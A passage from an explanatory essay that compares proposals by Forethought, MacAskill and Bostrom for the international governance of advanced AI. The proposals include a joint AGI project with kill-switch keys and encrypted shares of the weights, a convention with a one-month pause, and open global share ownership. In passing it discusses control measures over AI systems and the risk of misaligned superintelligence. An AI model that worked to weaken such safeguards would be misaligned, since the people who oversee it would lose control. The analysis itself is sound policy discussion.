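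Forethought also wants each country's voting weight fixed in advance. If votes depended on population, a country could take over the project by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

A joint project might itself become a world government if it left everyone else far behind. Forethought accepts this danger partly because it fears autocracy more. It cites a 24-country survey in which 64% of people approved of government by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition of democracies matters much more than moving from that coalition to the whole world. That may be true of the risk of tyranny, but the nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's people, and everyone else would have little reason to be reassured by the argument.

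A monopoly on the most powerful AI is harder to justify if alignment is solved. Much of the appeal of a monopoly is that a project with no close rivals could slow down to make its AI safe. If AI were already obedient, that benefit would mostly disappear, but one organisation would still control all the most powerful systems. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment.

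### What outsiders would get

Countries outside the project could be in good standing if they stopped training the most advanced models and didn't attack members. They would then receive some of the profits, limited access to the AI, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. Outside countries that didn't meet the conditions would lose all trade in AI and its products.

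The offer to China looks small. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the project, half of it divided equally and half by population, so China would get a little under 1%. Under the square-root formula, a Chinese government that thought it had more than a 10% chance of winning the race should refuse. China could buy more equity. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors.

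Outsiders would find the promise to respect sovereignty hard to trust, because they would have neither a share of the weights nor a key to the kill switch. Giving China, India and Brazil some of the keys would help, especially if several of them had to act together to stop the data centres. Otherwise China would see the coalition as much like an American project with more money and a more secure chip supply, and would have even more reason to race it or sabotage it.

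Sharing more of the technology would reassure outsiders but could spread dangerous abilities. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that an international project restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially automated AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill isn't sure this is technically possible. In a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one contributor suggested limiting membership, requiring contractors to have strong security, and giving each founder only an encrypted piece of the weights.

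These precautions make theft and terrorism less likely, but they can weaken the balance of power. An AI that can find flaws in Belmark's networks for Belmark to fix can also find flaws in Ardia's. If the project shares only medicine and economic advice, Belmark gets richer without getting safer. Belmark might instead receive a system that examines only Belmark's own networks and runs on chips that Belmark controls. The project would then have to make sure Belmark couldn't remove the restriction.

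### A convention at the start of an intelligence explosion

MacAskill also proposes a global convention to begin when AI reaches an agreed level. A panel of experts would use economic statistics and tests of AI to decide when it had reached that level. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for one month at that point. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates, who would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and how to protect democracy once people's work was no longer needed.

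The timing is meant to give delegates clear evidence that an intelligence explosion is near while other countries can still threaten the leader effectively, for example by withholding equipment. Delegates could also get better AI advice than anyone has now. A short pause is easier to accept than a long one, but American public models are only about three months ahead of Chinese ones, so the US would lose a third of that lead in a one-month pause if China kept going. Rivals could also use the month to steal the leader's weights.

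The larger problem is that a month is very little time. Intelsat's permanent agreements took four years from the first conference to taking effect, and they covered only satellites. Governments would have to draft most of the text beforehand. They should also settle the basic division of power beforehand, because the leader may be nearly certain of winning by the time the panel acts. If the leader has a 99% chance of victory, the square-root formula leaves less than 2% to bargain over.

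MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, as it largely did when countries wrote the United Nations Charter. It might keep its word afterwards out of principle, or because doing so required little sacrifice. But other countries would depend on American goodwill unless the convention also gave them some control over the AI.

### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the company or companies that build AGI. He sees this as a temporary arrangement for the years before full superintelligence, and thinks it could start quickly because property law and stock markets already exist. In a version based in the United States, a foreign government might be able to own up to 20% of a company. The American government would still regulate the company but promise not to seize it or force foreign shareholders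 to sell.

This could spread wealth more widely than a national project. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, and about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. But the coefficient only measures inequality of ownership, not whether Belmark could stop Ardia from using the AI against it.

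Owning shares can bring a lot of income and very little control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. Suppose a company has a million of the first kind and 10,000 of the second, and all pay the same dividend. If Belmark buys 200,000 one-vote shares, it gets almost 20% of the dividends but less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both income and control to be widely spread, but he suggests that founders might keep the shares with the most votes, or that only countries that accept certain AI rules could buy them.

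A larger vote at shareholder meetings would not bind the American government either. The government could forbid the company to sell its best AI abroad, and could buy that AI for its own armed forces. Bostrom accepts that China would probably continue its own projects for this reason, though perhaps with less urgency. He suggests that rivals might step back if racing clearly carried an extreme risk from misaligned superintelligence, but solving alignment would remove that motive.

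Critics also doubt that governments would respect foreigners' property once AI became decisive. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom replies that this affects whether countries will adopt the plan, not whether it is desirable. He also argues that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the United States. Investors might trust it less in a conflict. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had good reason to, but China would expect the same treatment in a war over Taiwan.

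Bostrom's better protections don't depend on the host government respecting property rights. The company could put data centres and copies of its weights in several countries, so that those countries could seize them if the United States broke its promises. Foreign governments could also hold keys to a kill switch. Powerful Americans who owned shares would have a reason to oppose nationalisation, since they might lose a lot of money. But those shareholders might be happy for their government to dominate Belmark as long as they still received dividends.
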